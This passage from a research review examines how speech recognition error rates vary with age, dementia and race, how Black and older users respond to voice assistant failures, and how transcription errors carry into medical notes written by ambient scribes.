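The software estimates A and b from a sample of the person's speech, here about 300 utterances per justice. For the woman with the highest error rate, adaptation lowered the WER at age 74 from 73.9% to 49.0%. Only 13 of the 90 hours of training speech came from women, so much of her original error rate probably reflected the training data rather than her age. Across all speakers, adaptation narrowed the gap between justices and lawyers from 11.4 to 8.7 points, and the justices' error rates rose more slowly with age than they did without it.

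Researchers have since assembled much larger collections that record the same people over time, but have mostly used them to study speaker verification, in which software checks who is talking. *VoxAging* (2025) covers 293 English and Mandarin speakers over 17 years and reports that verification gets worse as the voices age. In *VoxKnesset* (2026), a collection of Hebrew parliamentary debates, even the best model's verification error rate more than doubled over a 15-year gap between recordings.

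Those results confirm that voices change measurably, but a system can fail to identify an older person by voice and still transcribe every word correctly. *VoxKnesset* includes transcripts, so researchers could use it to repeat the Supreme Court study with current systems. They would have to account for the recording equipment, which probably also changed over those years.

### Comparisons that stop at 65

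Most recent tests compare age groups that include few or no older people. Ginjala and colleagues broke down the results of their nine models by age on Fair-Speech, where the oldest group is 46 to 65, and on Common Voice, where the oldest group they report is people in their fifties. The figures are WER:

| Model | Fair-Speech, 18–22 | 23–30 | 31–45 | 46–65 | Common Voice, twenties | Fifties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
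| wav2vec 2.0 large | 28.5% | 29.7% | 37.7% | 25.7% | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| Whisper small | 6.8% | 8.2% | 13.4% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 15.3% |
| Whisper medium | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 11.8% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 7.4% | 11.4% | 13.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 4.3% | 4.9% | 8.2% | 3.2% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 3.5% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.8% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
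| Granite-Speech 2B | 5.3% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 11.4% | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 5.3% | 6.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 9.8% |

On Fair-Speech, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (2.8%). Both models transcribed the same recordings, so if these voices were harder to recognize, Qwen3-ASR should have made more errors on them too.

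A small number of recordings that Whisper transcribed very badly could explain the contrast. Some of the same recordings may also explain why Whisper large-v3 had an unusually high and uncertain error rate for white speakers in this dataset. Herron and colleagues, who tested Whisper medium among other models, removed such outliers and instead found the most errors among people aged 31 to 45. That difference disappeared when they controlled for other traits.

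On Common Voice, however, all nine models made fewer errors for people in their fifties than for people in their twenties. The age figures are not adjusted for accent, and the younger volunteers may more often have accents that the models recognize poorly.

These reversals help explain why studies disagree about how error rates vary with age. A study's result can depend on which model it tests, how it handles a few failed transcripts, and which other traits correlate with age in its sample. The table has no figures specifically for people over 65.

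### Current systems and older speakers

Recent models can accurately transcribe the speech of people over 65, at least in short conversations. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) recorded ten Dutch adults aged 65 or over talking to Welzijn.AI, a prototype chatbot that asks about quality of life and frailty. The participants came from a volunteer panel at a hospital clinic for older people and played someone their own age to avoid revealing their own health information. The recordings contained 199 segments, totaling just over 11 minutes of speech.

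The team compared general multilingual models with two that other researchers had tuned, one on older Dutch speakers and one on Dutch in general. As an easier test, they added 200 Common Voice recordings of Dutch people aged 60 or over reading aloud. The error rates below ignore fillers, capital letters and punctuation:

| Model | Chatbot conversations | Reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 6% | 3% |
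| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 8% | 4% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 9% | 4% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 10% | 4% |
| Whisper medium | 11% | 6% |
| Whisper tuned on older Dutch speakers | 14% | 7% |
| Whisper small | 17% | 10% |
| wav2vec 2.0 tuned on Dutch | 36% | 19% |

The best general models clearly beat both tuned ones. Whisper large-v3's lead is less certain because the researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting that model's output, so any mistake they missed would count in its favor. That bias cannot explain why Voxtral, made by a different company, also did better than the model tuned on older speakers.

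That result seems to contradict the study that produced the tuned Whisper. In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) trained versions of Whisper on groups of speakers from JASMIN-CGN, a Dutch collection that includes older people talking to machines. They report that this cut WER by 65% for older native speakers, but they tested on speech from the same collection. A tuned model can learn a collection's microphones, topics and transcription style as well as its speakers' voices, and only what it learns about the voices will help in a clinic. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a good reason to test a tuned model on new recordings before choosing it over a general one.

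Van Dijk and colleagues could compare older people with speakers of all ages on reading aloud. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 4%, counting capitals, punctuation and fillers, both for people aged 60 or over and for Dutch Common Voice speakers of all ages. Volunteers who record themselves for an online project are probably healthier and more used to technology than most people their age. The conversations had no younger group, so their higher error rate may reflect the difference between talking and reading rather than age.

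Some errors were serious despite the low average error rate. When one participant answered "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), Whisper large-v2 returned a Dutch sentence thanking viewers for watching. In a conversation meant to assess someone's health, such an error leaves the person's answer out of the transcript.

Online videos give higher error rates. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang et al., 2026) tested 14 systems on about ten hours of older adults' English from YouTube, including natural noise and overlapping voices. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B was the most accurate, with a WER of 13.5%. Google's Chirp 3 had 15.3%, Microsoft's Azure 15.7%, Whisper large-v3 16.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe 36.9%. Tu and colleagues conclude that current systems still handle differences in age poorly, but the benchmark has no matching set of younger adults, so it cannot show how many of these errors are related to age. It is more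 useful for choosing a system, since the worst made almost three times as many errors as the best.

Some older people's speech may be difficult for any listener. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognition systems with native Dutch listeners on speech from children, older adults and Flemish speakers. In preliminary results, the systems did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better. This suggests a limit to what better software can recover from unclear speech, though the errors can still harm users.

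### People over 85

"Older adults" is too broad a group if speech changes most near the end of life. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WildElder*, collected 33.7 hours of Mandarin from 619 online videos and divided the speakers into five-year age bands. Because written Chinese does not separate words with spaces, they measured character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added characters in the same way that WER counts words. These are the results for their best model after they trained it on part of the collection:

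| Age | Sentences tested | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 1,477 | 12.9% |
| 75–80 | 383 | 16.2% |
| 80–85 | 380 | 12.8% |
| 85–90 | 130 | 20.1% |
| 90–95 | 30 | 24.4% |

Error rates rose sharply after age 85 but did not rise steadily between 70 and 85. The figure for people over 90 is based on only 254 characters, which could come from one or two speakers. The 85-to-90 group is larger but still small. Annotators estimated each speaker's age from video titles, profiles, appearance and voice, so some people may be in the wrong age group.

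The error rate was 16.9% for men and 10.4% for women, a difference as large as those between most age bands. The age comparison does not adjust for gender or regional accent. The increase after 85 is plausible and consistent with the oldest justice's result at 87, but it needs to be tested with many more people of that age. The test should also record their health, because dementia becomes much more common at those ages.

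### Dementia and mild cognitive impairment

Dementia affected error rates far more than age did in a study of voice commands. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) analyzed recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa over a video call. Thirty scored in the normal range on a test of memory and thinking, 28 scored in the range for mild cognitive impairment, and 25 had been diagnosed with dementia. The team ran the recordings through the small and medium versions of Whisper and counted only commands that people had read as written.

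Average WER was about 12% for people with normal scores, 14% for those with mild impairment and 32% for those with dementia. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The people with dementia were older than those with normal scores (78 on average, compared with 71). But when the team adjusted for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants, dementia still added 14 percentage points to WER.

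Age itself had no clear effect. WER rose by an estimated 1.4 points per decade of age, with a margin of error from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of about 5. The study therefore rules out a large steady effect of age in this group, but not a small one. It also included too few very old people without dementia to show whether errors increase after 85.

Dementia added about 25 points to the WER for instructions to devices, such as "turn the bedroom light on", but only about 5 for reminders. Length may explain part of this difference. One mistake in the two-word command "Alexa, pause" gives a WER of 50%, compared with 10% in a ten-word reminder. But people use short commands to control lights and other equipment at home, and one wrong word can make such a command fail.

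The effect of dementia also depended on the size of the model. By the study's estimates, it added about 22 points to the error rate with Whisper small but only 6 with Whisper medium. Cohn and colleagues chose these versions because a clinic can run them on a laptop without sending recordings elsewhere. A larger model might narrow the gap further, but they did not test one.

They then looked for features of speech that could explain the errors. People with dementia spoke more slowly, more quietly and at a lower pitch, with more shimmer. They also spent a smaller share of each recording in silence, although earlier studies had linked dementia to more pauses. A quieter voice, more shimmer and less silence predicted a higher WER across all speakers. The result for silence may be specific to the task. Speakers have to pause after saying "Alexa", and people with dementia may have paused less there,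 running the name into the command.

These features explain little of the gap. An increase in shimmer of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, was associated with a WER about one point higher. The same size of change toward a quieter voice was also associated with an increase of about one point, and a change toward less silence with an increase of about two. A person who differed this much on all three would have a WER roughly 4 points higher, but the difference between people with dementia and people with normal scores was 20 points. Something else, perhaps less distinct vowels and consonants, must account for most of that difference.

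The result for shimmer also differs from that of the Supreme Court experiment, where adding shimmer to younger voices did not increase errors. Shimmer in dementia may be stronger than the 5% that Vipperla and colleagues added, or it may accompany some other change in speech that causes the errors.

Everyday use is probably harder than this test. The team left out four people with severe impairment, who struggled to read the commands, and the remaining participants read set sentences, so they did not have to search for words. Cohn and colleagues point out that voice assistants often wait only a fixed time for a reply, so they can interrupt someone who speaks slowly. A WER calculated from complete recordings would not count these interruptions.

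### Black older adults

There is very little evidence on older Black speakers. Only seven of the 83 people in Cohn and colleagues' study were Black, and five of those seven had dementia. The study's estimate for race is compatible with a small advantage or disadvantage for Black speakers. The best evidence on race has limited coverage of older speakers. Speakers in the 2020 audit averaged 45 years old, and the Black speakers in Fair-Speech's published groups are all 65 or younger.

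Adding the gap for race to the gap for age is not a reliable way to estimate an error rate for older African American English speakers. The combined gap could be smaller than the sum if, for example, both gaps come from the same few vowels. It could also be larger, if a system relies on context to make up for unclear sounds but handles the speaker's grammar poorly too.

A study would need many more people to find out. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers per group needed to detect a difference δ in WER:

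n > 2 · (z_α + z_β)² · σ² / δ²

Here σ is the typical variation between speakers, and the two z values set the accepted risks of a false alarm and a missed effect. For a 10-point gap, the formula gives the researchers' rule of thumb of about 35 speakers per group. Testing whether the age gap differs by 10 points between Black and white speakers requires twice as many, about 70 people in each of four groups, or 280 in all, because it compares two gaps, each with its own uncertainty. The researchers would also have to record dementia and other illnesses, because a few more people with dementia in one group could produce a difference unrelated to race or age.

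## What errors do to people who use voice technology

When a voice assistant mishears a request, the user can repeat it, reword it, pronounce it differently, type it or give up. Researchers know about these choices mostly from users' own accounts, and they often recruited people whom devices already had trouble understanding. The strongest evidence is about how errors make people feel. In a 2023 experiment, a voice assistant made the same errors with Black and white Americans, and the errors affected the Black participants more.

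### What users do after an error

In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) followed 30 African American users of voice technology for two weeks. For five days, the participants kept a diary on their phones, which can record small failures that people would forget before an interview. Each time they used voice technology, they noted what they wanted, which device they used and how satisfied they were. Later they described a bad experience, re-created it on video and carried out a set task, such as sending a message or getting directions.

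The team chose these 30 people from 1,865 who answered a screening survey, and balanced them for age, gender, income and education. But it accepted only people who said that errors happen because of the way they speak, so the study cannot show how common that belief is. The study also had no white participants, and the devices date from 2021 or earlier.

A newer survey is larger but has a similar limitation. Between July 2023 and August 2025, Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, collected answers from 215 regular users of voice technology who said they spoke an underrepresented dialect. The 86 people in Atlanta were mostly Black. The other participants lived on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson, and included Black, Creole, Caribbean and Native American speakers. People could choose as many responses to a failure as applied to them, from a list that was shorter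 in Atlanta:

| Response to a failure | Atlanta | Other three sites |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 87% | 80% |
| Change one's way of speaking | 58% | not offered |
| Speak louder | not offered | 73% |
| Slow down | not offered | 71% |
| Do the task by hand | not offered | 69% |
| Pronounce words more carefully | not offered | 67% |
| Change the words | not offered | 60% |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 51% |
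| Imitate the assistant's speech | 16% | 33% |
| Ask someone else to do it | 10% | 29% |

These figures are shares of people, so they don't show how often anyone has to repeat a request or how often repeating works. Repeating should help if a passing noise caused the error. It is less likely to help if the system handles the speaker's pronunciation badly, because the second attempt will sound much like the first.

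Rewording has limits too, especially with names. One Gulf Coast participant told Liang and Wassink that Siri calls the wrong person when she asks for friends whose names have Black cultural roots. In Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), *Designing for Harm Reduction*, a South Asian American woman described mispronouncing her relatives' names so that Alexa would call them. One diary participant had an awkward conversation after Siri called the wrong person, and wished it had read the name aloud first. That check would help any user, whatever the cause of the error.

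### Changing one's speech

Of the 30 people in the diary study, 28 said they change how they talk to get better results. They described speaking more clearly and avoiding slang. When the team asked whether they had to do this because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, 15 of the 28 who answered agreed, nine disagreed and four were neutral. Only about half agreed that this was the reason, even though the study had selected people who believed that their speech causes errors.

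In interviews, users described the effort of adjusting their speech for voice technology. "I put on my white voice when I use it," a Gulf Coast participant told Liang and Wassink, referring to Siri and times when she wanted a quick result. A participant in Tucson said she thought much more about how she talked than she would in daily life. *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities on African American Language Speakers* (Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) also includes interviews with AAE speakers about this effort. Liang and Wassink draw on that paper when they treat repetition, exaggerated pronunciation and switching to another variety of English as demands on users' time and attention.

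Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, recorded how people talk to an imagined voice assistant, a close friend or relative, and a stranger. According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), the participants were 19 Black adults who had experienced problems with voice technology. Each asked the same questions in all three situations, which produced 153 recordings. The speakers talked more slowly and with less variation in pitch to the assistant than to either person.

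This is better evidence than a survey answer because the team measured the speech itself. The reason for the change is less clear. If people slow down because devices have often misunderstood them, those who report more errors should slow down more. Cohn and Mengesha found no such relationship, though with 19 speakers they could have missed a modest one. Speakers of mainstream American English also tend to talk louder and more slowly to devices, so at least part of the change may be a general habit. Only a comparison group could show whether AAE speakers change their speech more than others do.

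Speed and pitch variation are also weak evidence of dialect use. A person can speak slowly and still say "she happy" or leave the "t" off "test". The published results don't show whether the speakers used fewer such features with the assistant, or whether slower, flatter speech reduces errors. The speakers were addressing an imaginary device, so no recognition errors occurred.

### Typing and giving up

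Typing avoids pronunciation problems but removes the reason for using voice. Of the 22 diary participants who explained their dissatisfaction, seven mentioned having to do the task by hand and four mentioned proofreading. A woman in her fifties said of correcting a dictated text, "I might as well have typed it out myself." Another participant's message meant the opposite of what they intended.

Switching to a keyboard is harder for someone who is driving. One person Wenzel and Kaufman interviewed described being lost on the road while her phone repeatedly failed to recognize what she said, and she called the experience dangerous. They treat physical danger as a separate harm, based on people's accounts of such moments, but have no data on accidents.

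About half of Liang and Wassink's participants said they stop using the technology when it fails. The paper describes this as complete discontinuation, but everyone in the sample reported using voice technology regularly, so many probably meant that they gave up on a particular request, app or device. Liang and Wassink also cite research in which about 76% of people who found the effort and worries excessive said they would never return to voice assistants. That figure covers only people in that group, so it doesn't show how many users leave overall.

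To measure abandonment properly, researchers would need months of usage records from speakers of several dialects who started out using the same product. These records could also show whether people keep using voice for easy tasks, such as setting a timer, but type messages and names. A survey question about whether someone has "stopped" can't distinguish this partial use from giving up entirely.

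### Frustration and blame

Frustration was the most common reaction to errors in Mengesha and colleagues' diary study. Participants chose the emotions they felt from a list, and 23 of the 30 chose frustration, 15 chose anger, and 10 chose anxiety. Having to change their speech bothered 20 people and made 5 self-conscious.

Most participants blamed the technology. Nine said it wasn't built to pick up accents and slang, and six said it didn't understand their speech patterns. Five blamed the way they had spoken. But the paper's discussion states that African Americans attribute errors to their race "rather than the system", which doesn't fit these answers. When the team asked which personal attributes came to mind during an error, six people mentioned race and six mentioned where they were from.

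People can blame both a company and themselves. One Tucson participant told Liang and Wassink that she always thinks first about what she is doing wrong, though she knows the failure isn't her fault. An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A minority of participants reported self-consciousness about their speech, 17% in Atlanta and 36% on the Gulf Coast. More reported that the technology excluded them culturally, ethnically or racially, 44% in Atlanta and 52% on the Gulf Coast.

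Liang and Wassink point to a gap between expectations and experience, because over 80% of participants expected a system to understand them at least three-quarters of the time. But they didn't measure how often systems understood these people, and Mengesha and colleagues didn't measure their participants' error rates either. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the field, notes that most studies of users don't quantify disparities, while machine learning studies concentrate on measuring them. So nobody can tell from this research whether the people who feel worst also get the worst transcripts, or how much better they would feel if a system made half as many errors.

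### The same errors for Black and white users

An experiment can separate the effect of an error from differences in how often errors happen. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) examined whether a machine's failures affect people in similar ways to a person's misunderstandings. A microaggression is a small everyday slight, often unintended, that conveys something negative about a person's race, such as asking someone to repeat themselves because of how they speak. The study recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who used voice technology at least several times a week.

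Participants joined a video call and believed they were testing a new voice assistant, but a researcher chose each reply and played it in a computer-generated voice. Each participant got one of two versions at random. In the high-error version, five of the 14 replies were wrong. For example, the assistant failed to understand a question about the weather and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. In the low-error version, only one reply was wrong. Everyone then filled in standard questionnaires about mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem.

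Black participants who got the high-error version were more self-conscious than those who got the low-error version. They also had fewer positive feelings and lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their social groups. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 in the low-error group. White participants rated it 5.06 with many errors and 4.77 with few, a difference that could be due to chance. The errors also lowered White participants' individual self-esteem, but significantly less than Black participants'. On most other measures, White participants' results differed little between the two versions.

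Both groups faced the same scripted failures, so worse service during the test can't explain why Black participants reacted differently. This is the best evidence that an error can harm one user more than another, but it doesn't establish why. Wenzel and colleagues argue that a misunderstanding reminds Black users of racial stereotypes. Black participants may also have had more trouble with voice assistants before, so that each new failure added to an old annoyance. Both explanations could be true, and comparing people with similar histories of device errors would help to separate them.

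The team had also predicted more negative emotion, especially anxiety, but its summary of the results doesn't include this effect. The sample was fairly small, with 27 people for each combination of race and version, and their average age was about 26. Participants answered the questionnaires right after the session, so the results can't show how long the effects last. Partly for this reason, Wenzel and colleagues had already begun a field study of everyday use.

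The experiment's high error rate was also above what many users face. The team based it on the 2020 audit's word error rate of 35% for Black speakers, but that figure is the share of words that were wrong, not the share of requests that failed. The low rate, 7%, was well below the 19% the audit found for white speakers because the team wanted to imitate an ideal product. The experiment compared a very poor assistant with a very good one, so the effect of a smaller gap is unknown.

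### Older users

Many problems older people have with voice assistants involve more than speech recognition. *An Empirical Study of Older Adult's Voice Assistant Use* examined how 201 older adults look for health information. They used voice assistants mainly to confirm things and showed signs of distrust. In separate interviews, 35 older adults tried asking an assistant about flu, migraine and high blood pressure. They expected it to converse much as a person would, which led to breakdowns that even perfect transcription would not prevent.

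Older users may also blame themselves. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which older adults didn't know they had to say a wake word, such as "Alexa", and often blamed the device's errors on their own lack of skill. Relatives can also blame the user. One of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants said his grandmother used Siri to make calls because she found the iPhone's screen hard to use. Siri kept calling the wrong people, sometimes at night. Her family assumed she was giving the commands wrongly and pressed her to "say it right". On a later visit, they found that her commands had been correct. They replaced the iPhone with a flip phone and taught her to use speed dial.

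One grandson's account can't show how often such things happen, but it describes a harm that questionnaires about devices could easily miss. The errors lowered her family's opinion of her abilities, and other people then chose her new phone, so a survey of current users would no longer include her.

For people with poor sight or limited use of their hands, typing may not be a realistic alternative to speaking. *‘Siri, should I take this pill?’*, from the New Zealand nursing publication Kaitiaki, discusses a test of voice assistants on questions about medicines. The assistants' answers were generally accurate once they had understood the question, but they had trouble understanding it. The article suggests that repeated failures could be a serious barrier for older people who depend on voice. That is a reasonable inference, though the test did not measure what happened to patients.

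None of these studies shows how many older people stop using voice technology because it mishears them. Some may stop because they distrust the answers or never found the technology useful. Researchers should also directly test the timing problem that Cohn and colleagues raised in their dementia study. An assistant that stops listening too soon will cut off a slow speaker however many times they repeat the request, and waiting longer might help more than transcribing more accurately.

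### Black older adults

Harrington and colleagues studied what health questions 30 Black older adults in lower-income areas would ask and how they would use a Google Home speaker to ask them. In three phases, the team analyzed the questions, the points where communication broke down and what people did to repair it. Participants consistently felt that they had to code-switch, or move away from their usual way of speaking, so that the device would understand them.

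The researchers use the term "cultural code-switching" because the change involves more than words. Many Black Americans adjust their speech, expression and appearance at work or in other settings where they expect prejudice. This takes effort, and for people who do it all day, home is usually where they can stop. A smart speaker that works only with mainstream English takes away some of that relief. It may also make people less willing to ask about their health, although the study was exploratory and didn't measure whether anyone went without information.

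The study also had no younger, white or better-off comparison group, so the participants' difficulties could come from dialect, age, unfamiliarity with the device or a combination. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same smart speaker to older and younger Black and white people, match them for experience with the technology, and record how many attempts each task takes. The Google Home in this study is also several years old, so its failures may differ from those of current assistants.

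Better recognition might not solve every problem these users have, because a system could transcribe a song title, a dish or a name correctly and still have no information about it. One Miami Beach participant of Guyanese heritage told Liang and Wassink that she wanted a Caribbean version of Alexa with knowledge of both the culture and the Creole. For someone asking about diet and blood pressure, information about local food could matter as much as a correct transcript.

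### Disrespect or a product defect

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that persistent misrecognition wrongs people as well as inconveniencing them. Every recognizer has to sort sounds into words, which they consider morally neutral. They argue that sorting becomes wrongful when it keeps going badly for an already disadvantaged group because of a trait its members can't readily change, as is the case with accent for many people. If a system were 95% accurate for speakers of a "standard" dialect and only 70% accurate for AAE speakers, and stayed that way, it would treat some people's speech as less worth understanding. Choi and Choi call this disrespect, even if no one intends it.

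Choi and Choi use the philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea of "compounding injustice", in which a new harm builds on an older one. Mengesha and colleagues describe an example of the older harm. Schools in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wrongly placed eleven Black children in special education because teachers and tests failed to recognize their command of English. In 1979, a court ruled that the school district had broken federal law by ignoring the children's dialect. In Choi and Choi's view, a machine that misrecognizes AAE adds to this history of harm, while the same error rate might do less wrong to a group without such a history.

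They add that speech errors interrupt the speaker's train of thought, leave the machine in control of the pace and take up time, which they call "temporal taxation". They assume that each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to notice and correct. From this, they estimate that a five-minute call could last two or three minutes longer for an AAE speaker, and that a professional with 20 voice interactions a day could lose 30 to 45 minutes daily, or over 180 hours a year.

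These numbers are illustrations, since nobody timed any users. The call estimate implies about 12 extra corrections in five minutes, and the annual total uses the upper end of the daily range. Short commands give a much lower figure. If a share p of attempts fails and people repeat each request until it works, the average number of attempts is

attempts per request = 1 / (1 − p)

With the failure rates from Wenzel and colleagues' experiment, this comes to 1.56 attempts per command in the high-error version and 1.08 in the low-error one. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would need about ten more attempts with the high-error version, or roughly two minutes at 10 to 15 seconds each. The formula assumes that a repeated request is no more likely to fail than a new one, which is too optimistic for a name the system never recognizes. The time lost also depends on what people use voice for, and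 someone who dictates all day could lose far more than someone who sets timers.

A simpler view is that unequal accuracy is an ordinary product defect. Wenzel and Kaufman quote a description of this harm as "paying the same price for a less useful product". On this view, a company owes its customers a product that works, and when the product fails, what the company owes them depends on the time, money or safety they lose. The view has some support. The same systems also fail Scots, people with dementia and anyone in a noisy room, and we can explain why those failures are bad without appealing to disrespect. Mengesha and colleagues concede that some errors, such as calling the wrong contact, might be just as common for people who don't speak AAE. Some users also don't seem very bothered by the failures. One Gulf Coast participant said that most things aren't inclusive and that she didn't take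 it "that deep".

In the 2023 experiment, Black and white participants experienced the same failures but were affected differently. This counts against the simplest version of the defect view, which would measure harm by the number of failures or the time lost. A defender of the defect view can reply that products often harm some customers more than others. A food company has to consider people with allergies, and it can be at fault for ignoring them without having disrespected anyone. The experiment therefore shows that error counts understate the harm, but it doesn't settle whether the harm is also an insult.

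Choi and Choi's argument is weakest where it claims that poor accuracy signals to some speakers that their voices matter less, because not all users interpret errors that way. Only six of the 30 diary participants said that race came to mind during an error. The argument is stronger if it rests on what companies know and choose to do. Since the 2020 audit, developers have had public evidence that their systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers. A company that knows this and keeps improving its product mainly for other customers has decided whose speech is worth the expense. "Disrespect" is a fair word for that decision, but it fits much less well if the company didn't know about a gap or is working to close it.

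The two views also differ on how much a small gap matters. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B made far fewer errors for Black speakers than wav2vec 2.0 did, but it still made three times as many for them as for white speakers. Under the defect view, this is a great improvement because Black users lose much less. Choi and Choi would ask why the errors still fall mostly on the same people, but they don't say how large a gap must be to be disrespectful. The two views differ on workarounds as well. Under the defect view, a customer who has to type loses little if typing is quick and easy. Choi and Choi think people shouldn't have to give up their own way of speaking to get a service that others get by talking normally.

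Both views would support Choi and Choi's proposal to compare how long different groups take to finish the same task. In their example, two people both order a pizza by voice, but one needs 30 seconds and the other three minutes. A test of final success would score them equally. Timing the task would show how much longer it takes when people have to repeat and reword, and it would replace the assumed 10 to 15 seconds per error with a measurement.

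## Errors in medical, hiring and court settings

Someone whose phone mishears a request can at least try again. Patients, job applicants and defendants often cannot, because an organization chose the software for them and they never see the transcript. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) warns that recognition errors can lead to biased hiring and inaccurate clinical records. For that to happen, a wrong word has to survive several steps, and researchers have studied the early steps much more than the later ones:

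| Step | Medicine | Hiring | Courts and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts have more errors for some speakers | Observed in a study of ten patients | Inferred from tests on other speech | Observed, mainly with human transcribers |
| The errors reach the note, score or record | Observed in simulated visits, but not compared by race | Alleged in one complaint | Certain in court, where the transcript is the record |
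| Someone makes a worse decision as a result | Inferred | Alleged in one complaint | Inferred |

### Home care patients in New York

*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four speech recognition systems on conversations between nurses and patients of VNS Health, a large nonprofit home care organization. Nurses and patients wore wireless microphones during ordinary visits. The team recruited 16 Black and 19 white patients with an average age of 68, but transcribed only ten long recordings with little background noise, five from each group. The comparison by race therefore uses 860 utterances from only ten patients. Two research assistants with healthcare backgrounds wrote the reference transcripts, because commercial transcription services had an error rate of 14%.

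These are the median word error rates:

| System | Black patients | White patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe, general version | 50% | 33% | 0.016 |
| Amazon Transcribe, medical version | 54% | 37% | 0.0012 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 75% | 72% | 0.66 |

The fourth system, wav2vec 2.0, had a median error rate of 91% across all patients, so the team dropped it from the rest of the analysis. Zolnoori and colleagues conclude that every system was less accurate for Black patients, but Whisper's three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Whisper got most words wrong for both groups, so the small gap doesn't make it a good choice.

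The gaps for Amazon's two versions are as large as the one in the 2020 audit. However, each group had only five people, so one or two patients with unclear voices could produce much of the difference. The 860 utterances don't remove that problem, because they all come from the same ten people.

The error rates include mistakes in identifying the speaker as well as in recognizing words. When the software attributed a patient's words to the nurse, those words counted as missing. This happened most in quick exchanges. Amazon's general version had an average error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than 11. Short answers are unlikely to explain the racial gap, since both groups averaged about 13 words per utterance. The software may still have confused Black patients with their nurses more often, but the study did not measure that separately. The microphones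 recorded each person on a separate channel, so a clinic with the same equipment could avoid most of these mistakes by transcribing the channels one at a time.

Some of the words the systems missed could matter for treatment. The patients said 21 medical names, such as "Tylenol" and "Xanax". Amazon's general version got 13 wrong and the medical version got 10 wrong. Of 52 other names, such as "Sandy" and "Pennsylvania", the general version missed 28 and the medical version missed 33. Error rates for both kinds of name were higher for white patients, the reverse of the overall pattern, but there were too few names, from only ten people, to show a reliable difference.

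Both Amazon versions also did badly on fillers and repeated words, which can be signs of cognitive impairment. The general version correctly transcribed the fillers in 62 of the 146 utterances that contained any, and added fillers to 77 that had none. Errors on fillers were more common for Black patients. The paper's discussion section states the opposite, so the figures in the results section are the ones to cite.

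Zolnoori and colleagues used a program that counts words in psychological categories to compare the automatic transcripts with the human ones. For Black patients in particular, the general version of Amazon's system produced too many words for positive and negative emotions and too few negations. A missing "no" or "not" can reverse a patient's answer about a symptom. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) cites earlier research in which Google's and Amazon's systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time. Patients often answer yes-or-no questions with those sounds.

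VNS Health's researchers want to use such transcripts in software that predicts which patients are at risk. Zolnoori and colleagues warn that errors could lead to misdiagnosis or the wrong medication. Both are plausible, but the study did not examine any note, prediction or treatment based on the transcripts.

### From the transcript to the medical note

Many clinics now use ambient scribes, tools that record a visit, transcribe it and have an LLM draft the doctor's note. The LLM can use the rest of the conversation to correct a wrong word in the transcript, but it can also turn that word into a false statement presented as fact. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, measured how often errors reach the draft note. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes and compared the results with professional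 transcripts and with lists of what each note should contain.

Four of the scribes provided transcripts, which had an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could affect the content of the note. Of these errors, 19.5% reached the note, or about three per visit, while the notes had an average of 16 missing or wrong items. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the second includes the fifth scribe, which was the least accurate. Still, they suggest that most errors in the notes arose after transcription, when the LLM selected what to include. About three-quarters of the errors in the notes were omissions.

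A higher word error rate for a group of patients may therefore have a limited effect on their notes. As an illustration, if some patients' transcripts had twice as many errors and the same share of errors reached the notes, each of their notes would contain about three more errors, an increase of roughly a fifth. However, an LLM may be less able to repair a transcript that has errors in every sentence, in which case a larger share would reach the notes.

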